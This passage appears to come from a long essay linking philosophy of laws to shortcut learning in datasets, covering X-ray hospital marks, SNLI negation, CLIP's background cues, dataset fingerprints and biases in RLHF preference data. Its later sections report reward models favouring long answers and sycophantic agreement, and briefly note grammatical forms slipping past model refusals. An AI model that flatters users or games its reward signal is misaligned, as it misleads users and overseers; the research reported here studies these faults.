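Nancy Cartwright (1983), in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, found hedged laws in physics too. One textbook states Snell's law, which describes how light bends, for any two transparent materials, then about 500 pages later restricts it to materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction. Elsewhere Cartwright traces regularities to "nomological machines", fixed arrangements of parts, such as a battery or the planetary system, that produce regular behaviour as long as something shields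 them from interference.

A pooled dataset resembles such a machine. When researchers combine two hospitals' X-rays in fixed proportions, the arrangement reliably produces a correlation that lasts until somebody changes the proportions. Cartwright's account helps explain why a shortcut is reliable in its own dataset. On that account, the shortcut is as much a law as the regularities of a battery.

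Earman and Roberts deny that ceteris paribus statements are laws at all. In their view, fundamental physics aims at laws without such clauses, and a hedged statement elsewhere is a sign that scientists have found something roughly reliable and hope there is a precise generalisation nearby. (Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, replies that physicists can test hedged laws because they have methods for dealing with disturbing factors.) Earman and Roberts think the other sciences can do good work without laws, by establishing that two things are correlated in a named population, even among members alike in certain other respects.

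A claim that a pattern holds within a particular domain has no vague clause, and it suits datasets well. The X-ray mark is correlated with pneumonia in the pooled X-rays but not among X-rays from one hospital, which all have the same mark. Negation is probably still correlated with contradiction among sentences by the same writer, and cows probably still appear more often on grass than on sand within a region that has both. Comparing cases from the same source therefore rules out the first pattern but not the other two, and it works only if someone knows which sources to separate.

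### Invariance over a limited range

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalisation with exceptions can still be used in explanations if it continues to hold under some interventions on the things it relates. In an example he borrows from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, the position of a car's accelerator pedal determines the car's top speed quite accurately on a flat, dry road. The relation changes on a hill, in a headwind or after somebody cleans the spark plugs, but where it holds, a driver can use the pedal to control the speed. The principles of engineering continue to hold under many more changes, so they explain more.

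By contrast, suppose every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day is a dime. This would still be true if the weather in Paris changed, but a penny put into the pocket would not become a dime, so the generalisation fails under any intervention that could test it.

Among generalisations that pass this minimum, some hold over a wider range than others. Boyle's law is part of the ideal gas law, which for one mole of gas is PV = RT. Van der Waals's equation,

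(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT,

adds a correction a for the attraction between molecules and a correction b for the space they occupy. With the standard constants for carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure 0.4% higher than van der Waals's equation in a 25-litre container, but 11% higher in a one-litre container.

Woodward's account avoids both halves of the dilemma. The ideal gas law does not have to be true in all conditions, and within its range it makes definite predictions about what would happen if somebody heated the gas. One also doesn't need to know exactly where the range ends. Physicists used Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism long before anyone knew where they break down. They only had to know that the equations held for the case they were working on. Similarly, a doctor who uses a classifier needs to know that the next patient is within the range where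 the classifier works.

### Four proposed differences

The table shows how four proposed differences between laws and shortcuts apply to three patterns: cows standing on grass, Mount Sinai's mark appearing with pneumonia, and negation appearing with contradiction in SNLI.

| | Cows on grass | Hospital mark | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we explain and predict where it fails? | Roughly | Yes | Partly |
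| Does it support claims about what a change would do? | For regions, not single cows | No | Only from the requested label to the word |
| Can another pattern replace it without loss? | In clear pictures | Not in the pooled collection | Almost |
| Is its domain the one the user meant? | Depends on the user | Not for diagnosis | Not for testing inference |

### Explaining where a pattern fails

Scientists can often explain the limits of a law. Ladyman's example is ray optics, which works when the wavelength of light is small compared with the objects in its path; wave optics describes what happens otherwise. Shortcuts seem different because their failures usually come as a surprise.

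The hospital mark's failures are easy to predict. If the two hospitals have pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, as in one of Zech and colleagues' cohorts, the odds of pneumonia are about 110 times as high at the first. With rates of 9% and 1%, they are about 10 times as high, and with equal rates the mark does not help predict pneumonia.

Biologists often know less than this about the limits of their laws. Mendel's law of segregation is that each of a parent's two copies of a gene has a 50% chance of being passed on, but a gene that makes house mice tailless is an exception. Woodward quotes L. C. Dunn, who discovered the exception, to show that biologists often have to find such cases one at a time. Whether anyone can explain a regularity's limits therefore depends on what people know at the time. If having such an explanation were the difference between laws and shortcuts, the mark could have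 become a law when Zech and colleagues worked out why it failed.

Cows usually appear on grass because farmers keep them where they can graze, so exceptions in barns and on beaches are no surprise, though nobody could list them all. Negation is a clue because of the workers' writing habits, so it should be a weaker clue in texts that nobody wrote on request. It is harder to predict which other writers will share those habits, and GPT-4 turned out to have many of them.

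### Asking what a change would do

Woodward distinguishes passive claims about what to expect if a barometer falls in the usual way from active claims about what would happen if somebody pushed the needle down. For him, a generalisation must support active claims within its range to be explanatory.

Mount Sinai's mark on an X-ray neither causes pneumonia nor results from it, since pasting the mark onto an X-ray would not give the patient pneumonia and curing the patient would not remove the mark.

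Negating hypotheses does not in itself make contradictions more common. Suppose someone takes a set of hypotheses with equal numbers of the three labels and negates each one as a whole. Those that followed from their premises now contradict them, those that contradicted their premises now follow from them, and the neutral ones stay neutral, so a third are still contradictions.

Changing the label, however, does change the wording. SNLI's workers wrote one caption of each kind for every photo, which is close to an experiment, and they used negation more often when the caption had to be false. Asking for a contradiction leads to more negation, just as pneumonia leads to shadows. The pattern is therefore not an accident like the dimes, though it may not hold for sentences from other sources.

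Woodward remarks that we have no coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout or a kitten, and changing a cow into a camel is no clearer. We can intervene on the ground instead. A cow moved onto sand is still a cow, so the relation between grass and cows fails for single animals. But if irrigation turned a dry region into pasture, farmers would probably bring in cattle. The relation has a causal basis at the scale of regions, but a classifier is given only one picture at a time.

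### Doing without the pattern

Ladyman counts a pattern as real if it is indispensable to generalisations that predict and explain. One might object that shortcuts are dispensable because the intended pattern predicts and explains better. The same objection applies to Boyle's law, since van der Waals's equation covers the same cases and more. Replacing Boyle's law with that equation loses only some simplicity, because the equation needs two extra constants for each gas.

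In the pooled X-rays, the mark that identifies the hospital is harder to replace than Boyle's law. Sorting by hospital alone ranked the pooled patients more accurately than Zech and colleagues' network ranked the patients within either hospital. A perfect reader of lungs might not need the mark, but no such reader exists. A doctor at Mount Sinai would lose nothing by giving up the mark, because the doctor's patients are all at the same hospital.

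The background of a picture helps identify a cow when the animal is hard to see. Suppose again that cows and camels are equally common, and that 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. If a blurred outline alone gives a 70% chance of a cow, the odds are 7 to 3. Grass is nine times as likely with a cow as with a camel, so it raises the odds to 21 to 1, or about 95%. In a clear picture, the grass adds almost nothing because the outline is enough.

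Carefully comparing the two sentences' meanings would be enough to determine most of SNLI's labels. But about nine tenths of the pairs were never checked by other workers, so their label is the one the writer was asked to produce. When a sentence is ambiguous, the word "not" is still some evidence of what the writer was trying to do. The word therefore provides a few bits of information about the label that the sentences' meaning cannot, though that information is about the writer's task.

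### The domain the user meant

Sciences also limit their laws according to what they are for. Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, thinks that ceteris paribus clauses are nothing to worry about. On his view, scientists learn in their training which exceptions matter to their field. One of his examples comes from island biogeography, where the number of species S in a group depends on an island's area A:

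S = cAᶻ,

with constants c and z for the group of species and the islands. If z is 0.25, an island 16 times as large has twice as many species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the law fails for chickens bred on crowded farms, but biogeographers don't count this against it because farming is outside their subject. So the fact that a shortcut's domain depends on someone's purpose does not set it apart from a law.

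Lange distinguishes such limits from excuses. Suppose someone says she can run a four-minute mile, but after each failure she adds an exception, first for this track and then for sunny Tuesdays in March. It soon becomes clear that she has not committed herself to anything. Someone who defends a pneumonia classifier by excluding each new hospital where it does badly is doing the same thing. A limit is informative only if we can use it to infer something about cases nobody has tried yet.

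Limiting the claim to X-rays pooled from these two hospitals makes it accurate, but doctors want to make diagnoses outside that pool. The mark would be useful to an archivist who wants to know where old files came from. SNLI is meant to test inference, not the habits of its writers. Whether grass is a useful cue for cows depends on the user. A company that sorts farm photographs can rely on it most of the time, but a system that warns drivers about cattle has to recognise cows on roads.

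The intended domain comes closest to separating laws from shortcuts, but it changes with the user, so it cannot decide what is real.

### Where people can still disagree

The hospital mark is the easiest of the three cases because people can agree about where the pattern holds and why, even if they disagree about whether to call it real.

People can also disagree about how far the pattern of cows on grass extends. Ladyman points out that a model's usefulness often breaks down by degrees. The number of tectonic plates depends on how one defines a plate, though everyone agrees about the major ones. Similarly, cows clearly go with grass in a pasture and not on a beach, but a dusty field in a dry summer is harder to classify. One also can't tell from a collection with 99% of its cows on grass whether the true share is 90% or 98%.

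Negation is disputed for another reason, because the same word takes part in two patterns. It reverses the truth of a sentence in any text, but how often it appears in false captions depends on how people respond when asked to write them. A model that labels "Nobody is sleeping" a contradiction could be using either pattern. Editing the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger did, can help show which. Whether the habit of using negation to write false sentences also holds in the target domain depends on who will write the sentences the model judges.

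## Dataset patterns in web-scale training data

The people who wrote SNLI's sentences all worked from the same instructions. Large models now train on billions of pictures and pages that millions of people put on the web without shared instructions. One might therefore expect dataset patterns to disappear as training sets grow. Every website, camera and author has quirks, but the quirks differ, so they should cancel out when enough sources are combined. Only what the sources share would remain, most obviously the world they depict.

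To see how far this works, suppose that in source i a cue goes with a label at the rate

t + c + bᵢ,

where t is the rate in the target domain, c is a bias common to all the sources and bᵢ is the source's own quirk. If the quirks are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the average over k sources lies around t + c, with a standard deviation of σ/√k. Say that 90% of cows really stand on grass, that photographers everywhere add 5 points to this, and that σ is 3 points. One source will typically show between 92% and 98% of its cows on grass. A hundred sources together will show 95%, give or take 0.3. The quirks have gone, but the 5 points remain, and the larger pool makes the wrong figure look more certain.

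So the argument works only if c is close to zero, and there is little reason to expect that. People photograph weddings more often than queues at the post office. They seldom write that a banana is yellow, because their readers know. They upload the pictures that came out well. Adding more websites doesn't cancel the effect of these habits, because their users share them.

The argument that quirks cancel also assumes that a model learns the average across sources. Suppose a cue goes with a label 80% of the time in one source and 20% of the time in another of the same size. When the sources are pooled, the cue alone does not help predict the label. But a model that always identifies the source can use the cue to encode each label in an average of 0.72 bits instead of 1, and a model that identifies the source 85% of the time needs 0.87. Under Marty and colleagues' theory, training on a large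 dataset favours such a model. Whether quirks cancel therefore depends partly on whether a network can identify a picture's source.

### Naming the dataset

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained classifiers to identify which image collection a picture came from, and the classifiers did well. Researchers spent much of the next decade building larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with six of these. For each of the 20 possible groups of three collections, they trained a network on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on new pictures, one at a time. The network scored above 80% on 16 of the 20 groups, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. On one group, the network scored 84.7%, while twenty researchers who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

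The four groups with lower scores, from 62.8% to 72.1%, are the four that contain both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. A network that always recognised the third collection and guessed between DataComp and LAION would score 66.7%. Collections thus seem much harder to tell apart when they share a source.

With the real collections, training the network on more pictures made it more accurate on new ones, which suggests that it was learning general patterns rather than memorising. When Liu and He split a single collection into three at random, a network could memorise the training pictures if there were few enough of them, but it was right on only about a third of new ones. At 84.7% accuracy, a code based on the network's answers saves about 0.8 of the 1.585 bits needed to name one of three sources, so a picture's origin is a real pattern in Dennett's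 sense.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, 2024) studied what distinguishes the collections from one another. They removed most of the information from the images, then trained a new network on what was left. The table shows some of the results for the group of collections on which people averaged 45.4% accuracy.

| What the network could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
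| The original pictures | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| The estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| A map of which kind of thing fills each area | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by another model | 63.8% |
| The average colour of the picture | 48.5% |

A caption contains no information about file compression, so the collections must differ in what their images show. YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos, has many outdoor scenes with people, and its images are darker than those in the other collections. DataComp has many digital graphics. Zeng and colleagues also trained an image generator on each collection, and a network could identify from a generated picture which collection its generator had been trained on 77.6% of the time. Collecting generated pictures from the web can therefore reproduce the patterns of older datasets.

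These experiments show that the collections cannot all match the world, but not which one comes closest. A recognisable source does harm only if some cue goes with different labels in different sources. For example, holiday photos are easy to tell from a shop's product pictures, but mugs have handles in both, so a model can use the handle to identify a mug in either source.

### What mixing does to text

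Text datasets are just as recognisable. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied seven language-model training datasets, all drawn from Common Crawl and extracted, filtered and deduplicated in broadly similar ways. A classifier still identified the source of passages from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb 74.8% of the time. On C4 and FineWeb alone it scored 88%, compared with an average of 63% for two machine learning researchers.

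Some of the clues are in the layout. For example, the program that extracted text for the DCLM-Baseline dataset often put a blank line between sentences. But removing all formatting from C4 and FineWeb only lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.4% to 72.4%. When a language model rewrote every passage in its own words but kept the layout, the classifier still scored 83.2%.

Mansour and Heckel then trained small language models on the same amount of text from each collection and from an equal mixture of all seven. They report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token (a word or piece of a word). On two outside tests, one of Wikipedia articles and one of many kinds of text, the model trained on the mixture did best, averaging 0.06 and 0.03 fewer bits per token than the best model trained on a single collection. Similarly, in Liu and He's experiments with images,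 a network trained on a sixth of each of six collections had the lowest average loss over all six, though on each collection it did worse than a network trained only on that collection.

Pooling sources helps, as the cancellation argument predicts, but it doesn't seem to work by cancelling the quirks. On text from DCLM-Baseline, models trained on the other collections needed between 5.5 and 5.8 bits per token, and the model trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 5.01. The mixed model needed 5.06, although only a seventh of its training text came from DCLM-Baseline. If it had learned an average of the seven styles, it should have done considerably worse. It more likely learned each style and used whichever one fitted the passage. Mansour and Heckel's work is consistent with this. They found that models trained on several sources produce text from each in roughly the proportions of their training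 data. Classifying that text can therefore give an estimate of a mixture that the developer has not disclosed.

Learning these styles helps a language model predict what text comes next, which is its task. This becomes a problem if the model also associates a style with something else, such as whether an answer is true.

### Why CLIP copes with new kinds of picture

The best evidence for the cancellation argument comes from CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. OpenAI trained the original version on 400 million pairs from the web. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on a second test set that researchers made by repeating ImageNet's procedure, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP also does better on sketches and on objects in odd positions.

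Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated the cause. Since a more accurate model tends to do better on every test, they used a measure called effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ its accuracy on the new test. The function β gives the accuracy on the new test that one would expect from an ImageNet-trained model with the same acc₁.

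They first checked whether learning from captions was responsible for CLIP's robustness. They found the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures, then trained one network on this text and another on the usual labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP. Next they took 15 million Flickr pictures that do make CLIP more robust and trained a network on them with class labels instead of captions. They made the labels by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same pictures, and had similar effective robustness. Earlier studies had already ruled out the number of pictures, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the remaining explanation was the choice of pictures.

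Fang and colleagues credit the pictures' greater diversity, which is plausible. But all 15 million pictures came from Flickr, as did a large part of ImageNet, so this isn't a case of many sources cancelling out each other's quirks. The difference may lie in how the pictures were selected. ImageNet's makers wanted pictures of particular things, whereas Flickr's users uploaded whatever they liked.

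### Polar bears on grass

CLIP may still have shortcuts despite its robustness on these tests. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) object that researchers designed such tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. One test consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Wang and colleagues built a dataset called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead. They took wildlife photos from the website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and looked for animals that one CLIP model recognised much better against some backgrounds than others. The model correctly identified 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. CounterAnimal has 45 kinds of animal, each with an easy background and a hard one.

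A test made this way will exaggerate the weakness of the model used to choose its photos, because some backgrounds will look hard by chance. The CLIP model used here was 30 points less accurate on the hard photos than on the easy ones. But other CLIP models, which had no part in choosing the photos, also lost between 9 and 24 points, so chance can't be the main explanation. ImageNet models lost less. Each kind of model did better on tests aimed at the other, so neither this test nor the earlier ones show that one kind is more robust in general.

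The table shows some of the results. LAION-2B is about five times as large as LAION-400M, and its makers filtered it only loosely. A network selected the better image-caption pairs for DFN-2B. The last column is the error rate on hard photos divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| Network | Training data | Easy photos | Hard photos | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 1.8 |
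| Medium | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 1.7 |
| Medium | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 2.0 |
| Large | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 1.9 |
| Large | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 2.1 |
| Largest | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 1.9 |

Training the medium network on five times as much data of the same kind made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and better data do make CLIP more robust, because the drop in percentage points shrinks. But although better models make fewer mistakes on both kinds of photo, an unusual background still roughly doubles their error rate.

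The background itself doesn't explain all of this. A dung beetle on somebody's hand may also be at an odd angle or partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tried a method meant to separate each animal from its surroundings, but for two of the CLIP models, gaps of about 10% and 6% stayed nearly the same.

CLIP's other odd cues include writing that appears in a picture and words with two meanings. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found hundreds of such unexpected features, some in large versions of the model. They also found that classifying pictures by comparing them with a written description was less prone to a dataset's spurious correlations than training a new classifier on CLIP's output. One classifier trained on CLIP's output to recognise skin cancer used features of the background. A model trained on web-scale data can therefore still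 pick up a small dataset's spurious patterns when someone adapts it to a task.

### Habits of the whole web

If one website's quirk were to blame for CLIP's mistakes, adding others might fix it. Some cues depend on what people everywhere put in the same picture. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words occur together in the captions of LAION-400M. For each pair they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

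log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

If two words each occur in 1% of captions, they would occur together in 0.01% of captions by chance. If they occur together in 0.08%, the ratio is 8, and their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Knowing that a caption contains one word therefore reduces the information needed to encode the presence of the other by 3 bits.

Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing something from an ImageNet class beside another object, and tested how well a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified the class. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the pair's mutual information (a correlation of 0.97), and was 14 points higher for the most associated 5% of pairs than for the least associated 5%. Because rare pairs might produce worse generated pictures, they also pasted small pictures of objects onto real ImageNet photos, and the gap was still 10 points.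 The gap was nearly the same for the largest model they tried (13.4 points) as for the smallest (14.8 points).

Training CLIP further on photos with pasted objects cut the gap to 1 point on new photos of that kind but made little difference on the generated pictures. As with McCoy and colleagues' added sentences, the fix worked much better on examples like those used in training.

Cameras provide a cue that people cannot see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, examined about 40 million pictures from a version of LAION whose files record the camera settings. Pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds had different exposure times from pictures of kitchens, presumably because spectators photograph football from a distance and birds move. Photographers on every website face the same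 constraints, so a larger dataset would show the same correlation. But the choice of lens reflects where the photographer stood, so a football picture taken on the pitch with a phone would contain different traces.

To find out whether networks use such traces, Stojnić and colleagues made three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each, in which the camera settings correlated with the subject to different degrees. The stronger the correlation, the more the settings interfered when the trained network had to match pictures by subject. In another experiment, they recompressed ImageNet's pictures with 22 combinations of file settings and varied how often a picture got the combination assigned to its class. With no correlation between settings and class, the network's features contained almost no information about the compression. As the correlation grew stronger, the features contained more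 information about the compression, and also about resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers had not changed.

This is good evidence that networks learn the traces because the traces help predict the subject. Blurring, recolouring and greying the training pictures made a network much less sensitive to the traces, without anyone first having to identify every camera.

### An audit of 194 models

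Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public CLIP-type models. On one test, the models had to tell blond hair from other hair in photos of celebrities, where blond men are rare. On another, UrbanCars, they had to tell city cars from country cars. Its makers pasted each car onto a city or country background and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so that two cues could mislead a model at once. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst.

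Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but the correlation was 0.48 for the hair test and 0.05 for UrbanCars. The correlations with training set size varied less, at 0.59 for ImageNet, 0.57 for the hair test and 0.41 for UrbanCars. When two models differed only in size, the larger one scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average. But the larger model did better in 12 of these comparisons and worse in 13, and one pair differed by more than 45 points, so the average is not enough to conclude that increasing model size lowers performance.

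This seems to contradict the CounterAnimal results, in which larger networks did better and more data didn't help, but the averages for individual training sets largely remove the conflict over data.

| Training data | Number of pictures | Filtered for quality? | Worst group on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | 13 million | No | 21% |
| CommonPool | 128 million | No | 41% |
| CommonPool | 1 billion | No | 62% |
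| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | No | 61% |
| LAION | 400 million | Loosely | 60% |
| LAION | 2 billion | Loosely | 62% |
| DataComp | 1 billion | Yes | 62% |
| CommonCrawl | 2.5 billion | No | 54% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 2.5 billion | Yes | 50% |
| DFNDR | 2 billion | Yes | 79% |

Models trained on CommonPool improved with more data up to about a billion images, then stopped improving. Those trained on 13 million images scored only 3.8% on ImageNet. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images added only two points. One would expect this plateau if the pool's own quirks had averaged out and the shared bias had remained, though the models also differ in design.

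Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point difference between DFNDR and CommonCrawl to "curation alone", but their own averages make this doubtful. MetaCLIP2 also used curated data, and its models did slightly worse than those trained on CommonCrawl. Comparing DataComp with the CommonPool set of the same size, filtering made no difference on UrbanCars but a large one on the hair test, where DataComp averaged 81% and CommonPool 53%. Better data can clearly help, but a filter that selects pictures with accurate captions won't necessarily favor pictures with unusual backgrounds, such as cows in city streets.

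The audit covers only non-proprietary models with up to 3.6 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

### Chatbots that look at pictures

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces *SpuriVerse*, a test for models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the mistakes that seemed due to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny street. An image generator then drew each scene with and without the cue. The researchers kept 124 patterns for which removing the cue raised the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

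None of the 15 models tested did better on the original 124 questions than guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best two models scored 37.9% and GPT-4o scored 15.3%. The questions were chosen because GPT-4o had failed them, and other models may find the same questions hard, so these scores are less alarming than they look. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's o3 was right on 50.0% of those, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions from the same sources.

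Warning the models about misleading cues helped moderately, and training helped more. After training on generated pictures of some patterns, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters, went from 35.2% to 78.4% on patterns it had not seen. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, which suggests that many of the cues are usually right. People mostly carry umbrellas when it rains, so the pattern holds in the target domain and the sunny street is an exception. A model that learns to rely less on umbrellas will therefore get some rainy scenes wrong.

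The newest models in this test, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. We can't assume its scores hold for the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable in general and may or may not share these faults.

### Grammar and orbits

Language models can also treat the grammatical form of a request as a sign of its subject. If most training questions with a certain sequence of nouns, verbs and adjectives are about geography, a model may treat any question with that sequence as a geography question. Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that such links can override the words' meaning. After training on artificial data that tied grammar to subject, the open OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, did worse on factual questions. The links were also a security problem, because requests with a suitable grammatical form could get past the refusals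 of one OLMo-2 model and GPT-4o.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and the result doesn't show whether newer models have the same weakness. The suggested remedy is to vary the grammar within each subject. Adding more geography questions in the same form would only strengthen the link between that form and the subject.

A model may learn the wrong pattern even from data free of human habits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model trained to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A model that already worked with forces should have extended these examples correctly, but this one produced forces that fitted a nonsensical law.

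No photographer or caption writer had distorted this data. The model had learned regularities that were good enough for predicting orbits, much as Kepler described the planets' ellipses without a theory of force. Those regularities hold in the solar system itself, so training on more orbits of the same kind would be unlikely to replace them. For the same reason, matching predictions from several models trained on overlapping data are only weak evidence that any of them has learned the law of gravitation. An engineer who wants to steer a spacecraft off its orbit needs to know the forces, which these regularities don't provide.

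## Rater habits in human preference data

Preference data record which of two answers people liked better, and developers use them to train language models to give answers that people will like. Both the labels and what they stand for are human judgments, which makes it harder to say what a bias in the labels would be. People can check a model's forces against the planets because the force on a planet doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but preference data offer no such check.

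### From comparisons to scores

To make preference data, a developer collects prompts, gets two or more answers to each from language models, and asks somebody to pick the best one. The raters and their instructions vary a lot. For HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers chose the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare models on an open website. Some datasets have no hired raters. One called Stack uses the upvotes on a technical question site.

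A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training minimises the log loss on the raters' choices, so the reward model compresses those choices. The developer then trains a language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

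Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. Each pair has a long answer and a short one, and exactly one of them is right. Length is unrelated to correctness. The raters choose the long answer 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong.

| What the code uses | Choices predicted correctly | Bits for 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1,000 |
| Which answer is right | 65% | 934 |
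| Which answer is longer | 75% | 811 |
| Both | 75% | 720 |

Length predicts the raters' choices better than correctness does. The Bradley-Terry model fits the choices exactly if being long adds 1.30 to an answer's score and being right adds 0.90. A long wrong answer then scores 0.40 higher than a short right one, which corresponds to raters choosing it 60% of the time. Maximising the score can turn this slight preference into a fixed rule, because a language model that always produces the higher-scoring of the two answers will produce the long wrong one every time.

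### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one more often than not in three datasets. This was true of 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, which contains human judgments of long answers to questions, 59.6% in Stack, and 63.1% in RLCD, where a program generated the preferences.

Rater habits are weak patterns in the data. In WebGPT's 19,600 pairs, knowing which answer is longer saves only about 180 bits when encoding the raters' choices. Yet the scores of a reward model trained on WebGPT correlated at 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Training a language model on those scores lengthened its average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, just 2% of the improvement in score remained.

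They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. The table shows how often the trained language model beat the original one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Language models judged these comparisons in place of human raters, and they may favour length too, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model pushed the trained model to lengthen its answers with more description instead of repetition.

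Removing pairs until longer answers no longer had an advantage did not reliably help. On WebGPT it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward models had learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions mostly followed length, even when they were wrong. Length is easier for a network to learn than what makes an answer good, so the reward models seem to rely on easily learned features, as other networks do.

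Some of the correlation between length and rater preference is legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats part of the correlation as irreducible for this reason, and warns that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure onto others.

Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). When the correct answer was padded, an older reward model chose it over the wrong one much more often, while several newer models did so less often.

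### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters encourage it by having GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.

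Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant from 2023, scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Paid workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

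In this last result, the workers who chose the agreeing answer had probably been fooled by it. The result is not evidence that people like flattery, because the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. They also had no internet access, and the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

More recent work suggests that raters prefer agreement less strongly and less uniformly than early results implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. The third dataset, Community Alignment, has raters in five countries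 and aims to capture differences in values.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
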